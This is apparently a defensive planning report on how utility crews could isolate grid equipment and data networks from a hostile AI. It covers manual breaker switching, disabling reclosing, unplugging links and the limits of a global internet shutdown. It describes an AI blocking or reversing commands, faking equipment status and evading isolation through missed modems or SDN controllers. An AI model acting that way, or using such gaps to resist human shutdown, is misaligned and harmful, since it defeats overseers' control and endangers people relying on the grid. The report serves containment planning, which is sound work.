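For data links, the equivalent of the control-room command is a new rule in the network's control software that makes devices drop traffic at Northvale's boundary. It takes seconds and can cover hundreds of links. If the AI holds that software, whether an SDN controller or an ordinary management system, it can reject the rule, delete it later or falsely report that the devices have applied it.

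The wind and solar farms in the Polish attack had a smaller version of this problem. CERT Polska found that many had divided their networks into sections, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the division. The attackers probably used those rights to obtain a login that could reach every section. CERT Polska notes that they could also have gained this access by changing the device's settings.

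Software can't reconnect a cable that someone has unplugged. But an AI may still be able to send traffic another way, and many substations have a backup cellular connection, so unplugging one cable may achieve nothing. The AI might also show a remote operator false information about the network, but a person on site can see directly whether the cable is unplugged.

### The actions side by side

The classifications below apply to typical designs, and a site's wiring can change them. For example, a panel switch wired directly to the trip coil needs no digital device, but one that only sends a signal to a relay depends on that on-site device.

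| Action | Digital links it needs | Could the AI block it? | Could the AI reverse it? | Could the AI falsify the report? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a breaker from the control room | SCADA server, communications link, RTU or gateway, often a relay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on remote control |
| Switching feeders with central software | Central software, communications links, each switch's controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on remote control |
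| Changing network rules | Network control software and the devices it manages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on remote control |
| Automatic trip by a feeder switch | The switch's own relay | Yes, by changing its settings | Yes, if it can send a close command | Yes | Depends on a digital device on site |
| Automatic load shedding | A relay at each substation | Yes, by changing its settings | Yes, if it can send a close command | Yes | Depends on a digital device on site |
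| Automatic separation scheme | Relays at the boundary, sometimes links between them | Yes, by disarming it | Yes, if it can send a close command | Yes | Depends on a digital device on site |
| Gradual shutdown of a direct-current link | Control computers at the converter stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on a digital device on site |
| Opening a breaker from a relay's buttons or the substation's screen | The relay, and for the screen usually a gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on a digital device on site |
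| Opening a breaker with a hard-wired panel switch | None | No | Yes, until the crew disables remote closing | To the control room, but not to the crew | Needs no digital device |
| Opening a breaker at its own mechanism | None | No | Yes, until the crew disables remote closing | To the control room, but not to the crew | Needs no digital device |
| Unplugging a data cable | None | No | No, but traffic may take another path | To distant operators, but not to the crew | Needs no digital device |

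All three actions that need no digital device require a person at the equipment. The AI could still undo or bypass any of them until someone has also disabled the closing circuit or the other data paths.

### What the Polish attack moved and what it didn't

The Polish wind and solar farms that kept generating after losing their RTUs are a real example of how sites behave when their digital controls fail. According to CERT Polska's first report, the attackers also destroyed data in some substations on the computer that displayed the equipment's condition. In two cases they disabled protective relays, which then would not restart. Staff who drove to the worst-hit sites could have found that neither the remote link nor the local screen worked.

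At these sites, the report lists damage only to computers, relays and communications equipment, and none to the breakers' mechanical parts. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, puts the number of affected connection points at more than 30 and adds a heat and power plant that the first report had left out. This plant is smaller than the one in the first report and heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use stopped at about seven in the morning. The attackers had stopped the controllers and set a password, so staff couldn't restart them or change their programs.

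Staff got around the password by resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of the programs. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Staff began this work at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs. That is a good reason to cut the data links before restoring anything.

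The plant's staff didn't know that they were under attack. They assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that day had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other incidents. After more than three months of analysis, it found that the attackers had come from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Unplugging the plant's internet cable would have left this route open. As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had used it in a real attack before.

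Losing remote control of equipment is different from having an attacker operate it. On the same day, the same attackers cut off remote control of the wind and solar farms and operated equipment at the heat and power plant. If Northvale's control room lost contact with all its substations, the tie lines would stay closed, the 120 MW of imports would keep flowing, and most customers would notice nothing. The operators would have some time to send people out, although they couldn't respond remotely to the next fault. If the AI opened the tie lines, the operators would have only seconds before the frequency fell and customers lost power.

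A blank screen looks the same in both cases, so operators would need information from outside the affected system, such as a reading from a frequency meter plugged into a wall socket or a phone call to a power station. A screen that looks normal could be worse, because operators may see no reason to check.

The Polish wind and solar farms are an easy case because they can keep producing whatever the weather allows without instructions. If Northvale's own operators cut the links between their control centre and its substations, they would also need people at the region's power stations who could adjust output without the control room's computers.

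## Opening a circuit by hand and keeping it open

Suppose a crew drives to the substation at Northvale's end of the East line, which brings in 60 MW. The crew can open the breaker quickly, and most of the work is stopping the AI from closing it again.

Power companies have detailed rules for isolating a line, but those rules depend on a control room the crew can trust. In an example from Bonneville Power Administration's *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024), the rulebook of a US federal transmission operator, the dispatcher first opens the breakers at both ends of a line by remote control. A worker at each end then puts the breaker under local control and secures the disconnectors. If an AI may control the dispatcher's computers, the workers have to open the breakers themselves, and they should take local control first.

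### The order of work at one substation

Apart from that change, the sequence is close to what crews do now:

1. The crew confirms the switching order and finds the equipment. Bonneville's workers carry the order with them, compare it with the number on each device just before operating it, and check off each step. This prevents ordinary mistakes. It also helps if an AI has altered the on-screen diagram, provided the order came from somewhere else.
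2. They take the bay (the equipment for one line) out of remote control, normally by turning a selector to Local. If the selector is hard-wired, close commands from the control room can no longer reach the breaker. They also switch off automatic reclosing.
3. They open the breaker from the panel, so the AI has no chance to block the command. Bonneville has workers read the panel meters before and after. On the East line, the flow should drop from 60 MW to zero.
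4. They walk out to the breaker and read its mechanical indicator, a flag or pointer that the mechanism itself moves. This protects them from a false position on the screen. Bonneville doesn't let anyone touch a disconnector before checking that the breaker is open.
5. They open the disconnectors on both sides of the breaker and look at the gaps. From then on, closing the breaker connects nothing.
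6. They lock the disconnectors open and hang tags on them, so that neither a motor nor a colleague closes them again.
7. They test the isolated section with a voltage detector, which would reveal a source that everyone had overlooked or that a screen had hidden.
8. They report what they have done. The control room needs this because its own display may still show the line in service.

The crew has to know what result to expect in step 7. Opening Northvale's end stops the imports, but the line stays live as long as the neighbour's end is closed. If the neighbour reports that it has opened its breaker and the detector still shows voltage on the line, something in that report is wrong.

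Repair crews also ground the conductors before touching them. A crew that only wants the tie open can skip this step, and Bonneville keeps its ground switches open unless everyone involved agrees otherwise. Grounding the line is also risky here, because the AI could cause a short circuit by closing the breaker at the far end, and it might have altered the relays that should clear the fault.

### Stopping the breaker from closing again

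Many faults on overhead lines, such as a flashover from lightning, disappear once the current stops, so companies let a relay close the breaker again automatically, often within seconds. This reclosing relay normally acts only after a protective relay has tripped the breaker, not after a person has opened it on purpose. The crew can't count on this if the AI could have changed the relay's settings.

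When crews work on or near live lines, Bonneville switches off reclosing under what it calls a Hold Order. At some substations, a worker turns a cutout switch off and tags it. At others, the dispatcher disables both the reclosing relay and the breaker's closing circuit through SCADA, and an amber lamp lights beside the control switch at the substation. Bonneville prefers the remote method where it is available. That method is wrong for isolating a line from a hostile controller, because anyone who can apply the hold through SCADA can probably lift it the same way, perhaps while the crew is in the yard.

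The device that would restore power may also be away from the work site. Snohomish County PUD's *Tagging Procedures* allows workers inspecting underground switches to request a hold on the source breaker or on the nearest upstream device that can reclose. A crew isolating a feeder section should likewise account for any recloser that could reconnect it from the far end.

The most dangerous moment comes while a disconnector blade is moving. If the AI closes the breaker then, the blade has to interrupt the line's full current. Turning the selector to Local may not be enough protection, so the crew would ideally also disconnect the supply to the closing coil. The same battery usually feeds the trip coil, and pulling the wrong fuse leaves a breaker that can't open for a fault, so the crew needs a wiring diagram, preferably on paper. National Grid's *Operational and Safety Switching* (2025), the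 rules for the transmission network in England and Wales, treats disconnecting trip wiring as a last resort and requires a specialist to supervise the checks before the equipment returns to service.

Motor-driven disconnectors need more than a padlock on the handle, because a remote command could still start the motor. National Grid's staff remove the motor's fuses or open the small breaker that feeds it, then secure the compartment with a lock that has its own key. Snohomish County PUD's *Substation Switching Procedures* has workers decouple the linkage between the motor and the switch, then lock the switch open. Decoupling is probably the stronger defence, because the motor can then run without moving the blade. It also works on the utility's automatic sectionalizing switches.

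A tag may stop a colleague who receives a false order to close the switch, though it can't stop software. Bonneville forbids anyone to operate a red-tagged disconnector until someone has removed the tag under another approved switching order. Once the disconnectors are open and locked and their motors disabled, the AI could close the East line's breaker without bringing in any power.

### When the breaker won't open

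If the breaker fails to trip, the meters stay at 60 MW and the mechanical indicator still shows it as closed. The coil may have burnt out, the latch may have jammed, or the gas pressure may be too low.

Trying again can be dangerous, though it is the natural reaction. National Grid forbids staff to operate equipment that shows signs of distress and requires them to warn everyone nearby and leave the area. Some of SnoPUD's gas-filled switches have a small target that becomes visible when the gas is gone. A worker who sees the target, or isn't sure, must leave the switch alone and call the control centre.

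The usual fallback is to interrupt the current at the next station upstream. For the East line, that means opening one breaker at the neighbour's substation. The line stays live from Northvale's side, through the stuck breaker, and draws a small charging current. Before opening the disconnector beside the stuck breaker, the crew has to check that the disconnector can interrupt this current, because SnoPUD's simplest type can interrupt the charging current of only 2 miles of line.

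If nobody can reach the neighbour, the crew can open every other breaker on the busbar to which the East line connects. The stuck breaker then feeds only a short length of busbar, and the crew can open the breaker's disconnectors. But this cuts off any customers who depend on that busbar until the crew closes the other breakers again. Snohomish County PUD uses a similar order at substations without a suitable load-breaking switch. The transmission breaker that feeds the station opens first, and then the worker opens the station's high-voltage switch by hand.

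A flat station battery is easier to recognise because the indicator lamps are dark, the relays are dead and the panel switch does nothing. The battery is more likely to go flat the longer an emergency lasts. In the study of restoring the grid without SCADA, FERC staff considered a case in which a slow start let the backup supplies of RTUs run down over a wide area. They recommended that important substations have backup power that would outlast the normal batteries.

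When the battery that powers a breaker's trip coil is flat, the crew may be able to use the mechanical trip, if the breaker has one and the company's rules allow it. They could also bring a portable supply for the coil. Otherwise they have to go upstream again, and they shouldn't leave it until last, because relays without power can't clear a fault. If the closing coil uses the same battery, the breaker won't respond to a close command from the AI.

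### When the controls or displays mislead the crew

A selector that exists only in software may give no sign of trouble until the breaker closes by itself. The crew can look for signs of one, such as a toggle on a screen or a key wired to a relay instead of the closing circuit. A test command from the control room can't rule it out, because an AI could ignore the command and close the breaker later. If the crew have any doubt, they can unplug the network between the relays and the control room, isolate the closing coil, or have someone open the circuit upstream before they touch the disconnectors.

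Staff can detect a false position display when the screen shows a breaker as open but its mechanical indicator shows it as closed, or current is still flowing. National Grid has a status called "Do Not Believe Indication" for equipment whose position readings staff shouldn't trust, and its control engineers check for it before they issue a switching instruction. This works for failed sensors and disconnected supplies, but an AI that was faking a reading would not flag it.

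Each of the breaker's three phases has its own contacts, and one set may stay closed when the others open, so it is useful to read the current on each phase separately. If the panel meter is actually a relay's display, the crew needs another instrument, because the relay could be showing false values. When the evidence conflicts, the safest course is to treat the breaker as closed and interrupt the current upstream.

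Bonneville tells workers who find a disconnector in an unexpected position to stop and consult the dispatcher or the substation operator. The rule is sensible, but the crew needs to know in advance whom to ask if the dispatcher's screen may also be showing false information.

On some equipment, workers can't see the open gap. In gas-insulated switchgear, the disconnectors sit inside metal enclosures, and on underground systems a visible break is often impractical. *UFC 3-560-01* accepts a breaker or switch that workers have locked or mechanically blocked open on such systems, but calls for particular care in confirming that the line is dead. The crew then depends much more on the mechanical indicator and the voltage test. Snohomish County PUD's *Distribution Switching Devices and Equipment* tells workers to match the vault or switch number to the order, open the cabinet and check the switch's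 position by eye.

If the only switch within reach is a disconnector that is still carrying current, the crew should normally leave it closed and open the circuit further upstream. The exception is when the current has a parallel path. National Grid lets staff use disconnectors to move a loaded circuit from one busbar to another, but the control engineer must first check that a parallel path exists, and the worker confirms it by eye where practicable. Northvale's last closed tie has no parallel path into the region, so a plain disconnector can't safely open it under load.

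### Switching when the relays can't be trusted

Any switching operation can cause a fault. A disconnector may arc over to the steelwork, or an old insulator may crack as the blade moves. Normally a protective relay detects the fault and trips a breaker within a fraction of a second, which limits the damage and may save the person operating the handle. If the AI has disabled that relay, the fault continues until a more distant breaker opens or something burns through.

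It is therefore safer to cut the power from a neighbouring station with sound relays, while everyone stays out of the yard, than to work on a live bay whose protection is in doubt. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who both investigated the Ukrainian attacks, think a utility might legitimately de-energize a line if it detected an intruder manipulating the equipment, much as utilities already shut off lines when wildfire risk is high.

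Closing a circuit is generally more dangerous than opening one. Opening a breaker removes a source of energy, whereas closing one applies full voltage to equipment that may have a fault or a forgotten ground on it, and the crew then depends on the relays to reopen the breaker if anything is wrong. Isolation mostly involves opening breakers, but crews may have to close some to restore a busbar they have cleared, and they will certainly have to when Northvale rejoins the grid. A real attack may have been designed to exploit the danger of closing them.

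### The attack near Kyiv in December 2016

At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, the remote terminal units (RTUs) at Pivnichna, a 330-kilovolt substation just outside Kyiv, went offline and part of the city lost power. C4ISRNET, a US defence technology news site, reports that power was fully restored at 1:05 a.m. International Business Times' *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports a loss of 200 MW, about a fifth of what the city uses at night. Tucker estimates in *Ukrainian Power Company “99% Certain” Blackout Result of Cyber Attack* that the outage affected 100,000 to 200,000 people.

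Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the head of the grid company Ukrenergo, wrote that his specialists quickly switched the equipment to manual mode and began restoring power 30 minutes later. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016), he said they had finished within an hour and 15 minutes. C4ISRNET reports that the repair was easier because the attackers had only deactivated the remote terminal units (RTUs), whereas they had permanently disabled them in an attack a year earlier.

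In June 2017, two security companies described malicious software that they linked to the 2016 outage. It could send commands to breakers in several standard languages that substations use, and it had a module that erased files to slow recovery. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, one company's announcement, stated that attackers had used the software in the 2016 attack. Lee, who runs Dragos, and Conway write that it could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015.

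The software also came with a tool for attacking protective relays. It was supposed to stop the relays from responding, which would have left them unable to trip a breaker, but it didn't work. SecurityWeek identifies the target as a known weakness in a line of Siemens relays.

Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, later argued that the outage was only the first stage of the attack, although most people had at first seen turning the lights off as its goal. In his reading, the attackers opened the breakers, erased files so that operators could not see or control the substation from their screens, and then tried to disable the protective relays. They could expect the staff to hurry out and restore power by hand. If the staff had closed the breakers without working protection, a fault or an overload could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace.

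The software certainly existed, and its design supports Slowik's account. Disabling relays does little to prolong a blackout once the breakers are open, but it makes sense as preparation for the moment when they close. Marina Krotofil, who helped investigate the attack, had already said in January 2017 that the attackers "couldn't achieve all their goals", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*. But she also said that they had not meant the attack to be large, which fits his account less well.

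The link between the software and the outage was less certain, at least at first. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, rated the link 3 out of 5, or "possibly true". Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the software on its systems. The assessors gave the two companies' reports 4 out of 5 overall and thought the effects were exactly what such software would cause. Lee, one of the document's three authors, took no part in the scoring because Dragos had produced one of the reports.

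The attackers' purpose is even harder to establish. Slowik inferred it from the tools and the order in which the attackers used them, and Dragos calls physical damage their "most-likely intention". E-ISAC's assessors found that the evidence was consistent with a test or a demonstration. The software had capabilities that this attack didn't need, so the attackers might have been testing the relay tool too. Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* quotes a much more confident Slowik, who said the sequence strongly indicated a plan to do more than cause a blackout of a few hours.

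His explanation is more convincing, but it is still an inference about a plan that failed. Whether or not it is right, crews can benefit from checking that the relays are responding and have the right settings before they close a breaker after an attack. The check would lengthen a blackout somewhat, but losing a large transformer could lengthen it far more.

### Who may switch, and how long a site takes

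Companies restrict this work to people they have authorised. At Bonneville Power Administration, substation operators carry out switching orders, and in an emergency the dispatcher can approve another qualified switchman. The *Switching Operators Manual Distribution* from Horizon Power, a utility in Western Australia, describes separate authorisation levels for fault response, distribution switching and substation switching. The fault-response level covers disconnecting damaged equipment on distribution systems that are already dead. A plan that counted everyone with a switching certificate would therefore include people who have never been allowed to open a breaker in a live substation.

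The time it takes to gain authorisation depends on the company, the equipment and the person's experience, and there doesn't seem to be a standard. For someone with no background in electrical work, it is probably safer to assume years than weeks. An experienced switchman from another company may need much less time, but still has to learn the local equipment and rules. Nobody should expect to train new substation switchers during the emergency.

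National Grid lets trainees switch under the direct supervision of an authorised person, who takes full responsibility for the result. It also lets helpers assist with the physical effort, for example on the hand-operated earth switches at 400 kilovolts.

One authorised person can do much of the work. National Grid prefers staff to switch alone where practicable, because company is a distraction. They may answer their mobile phones only for calls about the switching. Riskier jobs require two people, including overriding an interlock or operating equipment without an interlock while standing beside the switch. Both people receive the same instruction and inspect the layout. One then operates the switch while the other checks that it is the right one.

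A crew facing a hostile controller is quite likely to need this arrangement, because a faked breaker position can make the interlocking block the disconnectors, and the crew then has to override it. Two authorised people per substation is therefore a reasonable minimum for planning, though one may be enough at a simple site. Opening both ends of the East line would take two such crews, unless one crew drove between them.

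The rules allow some switching without permission. Bonneville lets any switchman de-energize equipment on their own judgment when life or property is in danger, and tell the dispatcher as soon as practical. If an emergency has cut off all communications, switchmen may do the necessary switching and tagging by themselves. National Grid also allows emergency switching without an instruction from the control room. An authorised person who found the East line's breaker opening and closing by itself might not have to wait for a call.

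The best public figures for how long the work takes at one site come from the Kyiv attack. They give a usable planning range of 30 to 75 minutes per substation, not counting the drive, but they come from a single case in which Ukrenergo's staff were reconnecting a large substation. Northvale's crew would be isolating one line, so they would have fewer switches to operate, but they would need extra time to find the closing circuit, disable the motors and check a selector they didn't trust.

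Just opening the breaker might take only a few minutes once the crew arrives. If the AI is already causing damage through the tie, it could be worth doing this first, as long as someone stays to finish securing the breaker. If the whole crew drives straight on to the next substation, the breaker might close again without their knowing.

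## Disconnecting data networks without trusting their control software

After a crew has locked open the East line's disconnectors, someone still has to cut the data links separately. Network engineers normally do this by changing settings, often remotely, but they can't rely on that method if an AI controls the management software.

### What the July 2026 guidance recommends

In July 2026 several governments' cybersecurity agencies published joint advice on cutting vital equipment off from other networks. The document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guide to isolating vital systems, which the Australian agency wrote with counterparts in allied countries, including the United States and Canada. They had state-backed hackers and criminals in mind, not AI, but the aim is the same. An operator should be able to disconnect its OT from everything else and keep delivering electricity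 or water. The path to that has six steps:

1. List the smallest set of systems and networks that the service needs.
2. Identify the customers who matter most, such as military sites and other essential services, and set a target for what they need, for example a number of megawatts.
3. Group the equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack.
4. Map every connection into those groups and mark where someone could cut it. The map should include vendors' logins, cloud services and links to other utilities.
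5. Build the separation and the cut points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

Five of these steps come before there is a plan to follow. A utility that skipped them would have to do the fourth during the emergency, with crews tracing cables by hand.

The agencies illustrate the last step with a fictitious electricity transmission company, which isolates itself in five stages as a threat gets worse:

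1. It stops remote workers from reaching the OT.
2. It stops staff on its own premises from reaching the OT remotely.
3. It cuts all connections between the OT and other systems, such as the office network.
4. It cuts the less important links to other organisations' OT.
5. It cuts the OT off completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. This works well when a threat builds over days, because each stage disrupts the business a little more than the last. It is less suited to an AI that already controls substations. The first two stages mostly change permissions on computers that the AI may control, so Northvale's staff would probably do better to skip them and disconnect the cables. The agencies also say that a gradual plan must still aim for total isolation. They recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only a few can miss some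 of their dependencies.

Many utilities rent circuits from telephone companies to reach distant substations, and they can't physically isolate those substations while using the circuits. The agencies tell them to treat any such service as "untrusted and potentially hostile". The utility puts a dedicated encryption device at each end of the circuit. The device accepts only traffic that belongs to the encrypted connection, and nobody can manage it from the telephone company's side. An AI inside the telephone company could then delay or block messages but couldn't read or forge them without the keys. Encryption doesn't protect against an AI in the utility's own control centre, because the devices would encrypt its commands like any others.

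The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are also wary of software-defined networks (SDNs) and similar automation tools, because an attacker may exploit the software between the policy that staff choose and the settings on each device. They therefore class separation made with these tools as logical separation, which lacks the assurance of physical separation. This is an expert judgement, not a test result, though it fits what happened at the Polish wind and solar farms.

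### A missing controller and a hostile one

Suppose the server that runs Northvale's SDN controller burns out. Most traffic keeps flowing under the rules already on the switches. The first problems come from traffic that matches none of those rules, because switches often rely on the controller for instructions on handling it. Some rules also expire on a timer.

OpenFlow, a standard for communication between controllers and switches, gives the owner two choices for what a switch does when it loses contact with its controller. The switch can keep its existing rules and drop any traffic that needs a new decision from the controller, or, if the hardware supports it, go back to working as an ordinary switch that finds its own paths. The second choice keeps more services running, but it can also join sections of the network that only the controller's rules were keeping apart. A crew that unplugs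 a controller to isolate part of a network could connect it to other parts instead, so they should first find out which choice the owner made.

A missing controller is at least predictable, because it sends no new rules. A hostile one can undo an engineer's changes, open a path around a cable that a crew has just unplugged, copy traffic to another destination, or lock engineers out of the devices. It can do this on hundreds of devices within seconds, faster than crews working on one device at a time can respond.

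The crews would therefore want to start by unplugging the servers that the hostile controller runs on, so that the network has no controller at all. They have to unplug every one, because controllers often run on a group of servers, sometimes in different buildings, so that one can take over from another.

This freezes the network but leaves the AI's last rules in place. Someone then has to visit the important devices, connect a clean laptop to each console port (a socket for direct, in-person access) and compare the settings with an offline copy. If the AI may have altered the device's own software, the settings it displays aren't good evidence, and it is safer to swap the device for a clean one. Conventional networks have a similar problem because their owners often use central software to send settings to every router.

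### Six ways to cut a link

| Method | What it depends on | How the link could come back |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | The firewall's software and its administrator logins | Anyone with those logins deletes or bypasses the rule |
| Virtual network | Correct settings on every shared switch along the path | A changed setting on one switch can join the networks |
| Switching off a port by command | The software of the router or switch | Another command turns the port on again |
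| Cutting power to a router | No software, if a person removes every power supply | Someone restores the power, or traffic uses another router |
| Unplugging fibre | No software | Someone plugs it in, or traffic uses another path |
| One-way data diode | Hardware that somebody installed correctly in advance | Someone adds a cable or another path around it |

A virtual network, or VLAN, is a group of devices that share switches with other groups but can't exchange traffic with them directly. The agencies call such controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others, and accept them only as a temporary measure. Firewall rules and switched-off ports are still useful, because an engineer can apply them in seconds and they may slow the AI down until a crew arrives. But a screen showing a port as off isn't enough reason to cross its link off the list.

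Cutting the power to a network device does not always break the connection. Large routers have two or more power supplies, often on separate circuits with battery backup. Some sites use power strips that staff can switch over the network, and an AI could switch one back on, so it is better to pull the cords out. A few security devices contain a bypass that joins their two cables when the power fails, so turning one off stops the inspection but leaves the link working.

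A data diode lets traffic through in one direction only. In a simple optical design, the sending side has only a transmitter and the receiving side has only a receiver, so no software setting can reverse the flow. Northvale's substations could send measurements out through a diode but could not receive commands through it. The agencies rate well-designed diodes above ordinary gateways and think the diodes could keep some data moving during a long isolation. They also warn that badly deployed ones can do harm, for example by dropping the replies that two machines exchange to set up a connection. A diode that points outwards also doesn't stop an AI inside from sending information out.

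That leaves unplugging as the best method for most links, although it can break things the crew wanted to keep. Some protective relays compare the current at the two ends of a line over a fibre connection, and they can't do this if somebody unplugs the wrong pair of fibres. Control computers may rely on an office server to check logins, look up other machines' names or set their clocks. The agencies want operators to remove these dependencies in advance and to keep a paper copy of the plan. The crew should also label each plug before removing it, so that someone can put it back correctly later.

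The agencies advise checking the routing tables after the cut for paths that shouldn't exist, and repeatedly testing whether machines on one side can reach the other. If an AI may control the routers, those tables could be false. A test from a laptop the crew brought is better evidence, and so is an unlit indicator light beside an empty socket.

### Radio, mobile and satellite paths

A crew can unplug every cable leaving a building and still miss a working connection. Besides rented circuits, the agencies' list of paths to look for includes point-to-point radio, satellite, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which the attackers used to enter the Polish heat and power plant.

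Radio links between substations usually have a dish on a mast, which is easy to spot. A mobile modem can be as small as a paperback and sit inside a cabinet, and a transformer monitor may come with one built in. Some older substations also send signals along the high-voltage line.

For the external equipment, the crew can disconnect the antenna and the power. Both steps are needed because a modem near a mast may still get a weak signal without its antenna. A built-in modem may have no separate switch, so the crew may have to turn off the whole monitor and lose its readings. The mobile company could block all of a utility's SIM cards at once, which is much faster than driving to each site, but it would do so through its own control software, so it makes sense to ask for the block and still send people to remove the modems.

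### When engineers lose their own way in

Out-of-band management lets engineers who have lost control of a network reach its equipment by a path that doesn't use that network. Typically each router has a separate management port, which connects to its own cables or to a modem on another company's network. The agencies recommend dedicated management ports and workstations that staff use only for network management.

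Rogers, a large Canadian telephone and internet company, showed in 2022 how bad things get without such a path. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, the company's management network ran over the same core network that carried its customers' traffic. The outage went as follows, in Eastern time:

- At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, during an upgrade, staff deleted a filter from the settings of a router.
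- By 4:58, a flood of routing information had overwhelmed the core routers. Mobile, home phone and internet services failed across Canada.
- About two hours after the deletion, staff reached the operations centre.
- After nearly five hours, Rogers sent other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites, because its staff relied on Rogers phones and couldn't talk to each other.
- After about 14 hours, engineers identified the cause.
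- At 7:00 a.m. on 9 July, 26 hours after the core failed, the outage ended.

More than 12 million Rogers customers, including energy companies, lost service. Remote staff couldn't get into the management network, and neither the operations centre nor other critical sites had a backup link through another company, so Rogers had to send people to the routers. Engineers had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. At 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two rival companies about possible cyberattacks.

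Symmetrical Data Security (2022), a security blog, quotes Rogers as saying that during the repair it regained management access and then disconnected the routers causing the trouble. Xona Partners reports that Rogers has since built a separate management network and added backup links from other companies.

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 had already shown that a separate path can fail too. A command meant to measure spare capacity on the network between its data centres shut down all the connections instead. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* quotes the company's explanation that an auditing tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook (2021) adds that an automatic safety feature made the outage worse. When the sites that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, the feature classed those sites as unhealthy and withdrew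 their routes.

Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, an outside account, dates the start of the trouble to about 15:40 UTC. ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis* puts the end at about 22:45, a little over seven hours later. Facebook's engineers had lost both normal and out-of-band access, so they had to travel to the data centres. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. Employees were also locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

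Optus, an Australian telephone company, had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. Its network went down shortly after 4 a.m., when a flood of routing changes made key routers disconnect themselves. Service came back over the afternoon. Optus told a Senate inquiry that staff had to visit some sites to reconnect or restart routers.

These outages were accidents, so faults stayed fixed once the engineers had corrected them. A hostile controller could have undone each repair, sent staff to the wrong building, or left their phones working in order to eavesdrop. The outages don't show how long recovery would take against such a controller, although 26 hours looks optimistic for an outage on that scale.

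26 hours is probably too pessimistic an estimate for cutting links. Rogers had to find an unknown fault and then restore a national network without overloading it, while a crew cutting a link only has to find the right plug and pull it. The outages are more useful as evidence of the practical problems surrounding that step. People arrived late, couldn't call each other and had trouble getting through doors, and they would have the same problems if an AI had caused the failure.

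A spare modem on every router is a great help after accidental outages like these, but if an AI has stolen the logins, each modem is another way in. Crews therefore have to cut these out-of-band links too. Ideally they would cut them last, but only if they have good reason to think the AI can't use them.

### Counting the plugs at one utility

Suppose one of Northvale's utilities has a control centre, a backup centre and 40 substations. The figures below are invented, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary.

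Each centre has six connections to the outside: two internet lines, the office network, a link to the neighbouring grid's operator, a vendor's maintenance line and a satellite terminal. Each also has three connections towards the substations: two fibres into the utility's own network and a line from the mobile company that provides the backup links. That makes nine connections per centre, or 18 across the two centres.

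Each substation has two fibre connections and one mobile modem, which adds 120. Ten of the substations also have a transformer monitor that sends data to its manufacturer over its own modem. The total is 148 connections at 42 sites.

How many of them the crews have to cut depends on where the AI is:

| Purpose | Connections to cut | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the two centres from commanding the substations | 6 | 2 |
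| Cut the utility off from all outside networks | 64 | 42 |
| Cut every site off from every other site and from outside | 148 | 42 |

The first option requires two people to pull six plugs. If the AI is only in the control centres, the substations would then stop receiving its commands. But the substations could still exchange traffic with one another, and their modems would still be on the mobile network, so this fails if the AI has copies in the substations or on the mobile network.

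The 64 connections in the second row are the 12 outside links at the centres, the two lines from the mobile company, the 40 mobile modems and the ten monitors. Cutting only these leaves the utility's own fibre network in place, so staff can still view the substations remotely if they trust what they see. If all 148 connections are cut, somebody has to be at a substation to know what is happening there.

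Missing even one connection can defeat the isolation. If crews find each connection with 98% reliability, and their mistakes are independent, they have about a 27% chance of finding all 64 and only a 5% chance of finding all 148. But real mistakes come in groups. A utility that has forgotten one of a manufacturer's ten modems has probably forgotten all ten, and a good inventory would catch them together. In either case, time spent on the list is likely to help more than working faster at the sites.

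### Why a global shutdown is so much harder

In the RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer considers whether people could shut down the whole internet in response to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He looks at three methods that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and he doubts that any of them would work.

The first method is to attack the Border Gateway Protocol, which separate networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest carriers withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of those carriers at once, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the withdrawals.

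The second option targets the domain name system, which turns names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more manageable option. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, people would be in serious trouble, but an AI could keep a list of the numbers and use those instead.

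The third option is to disconnect cables. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks together, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Crews could disrupt most traffic by disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables. Disconnecting more would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

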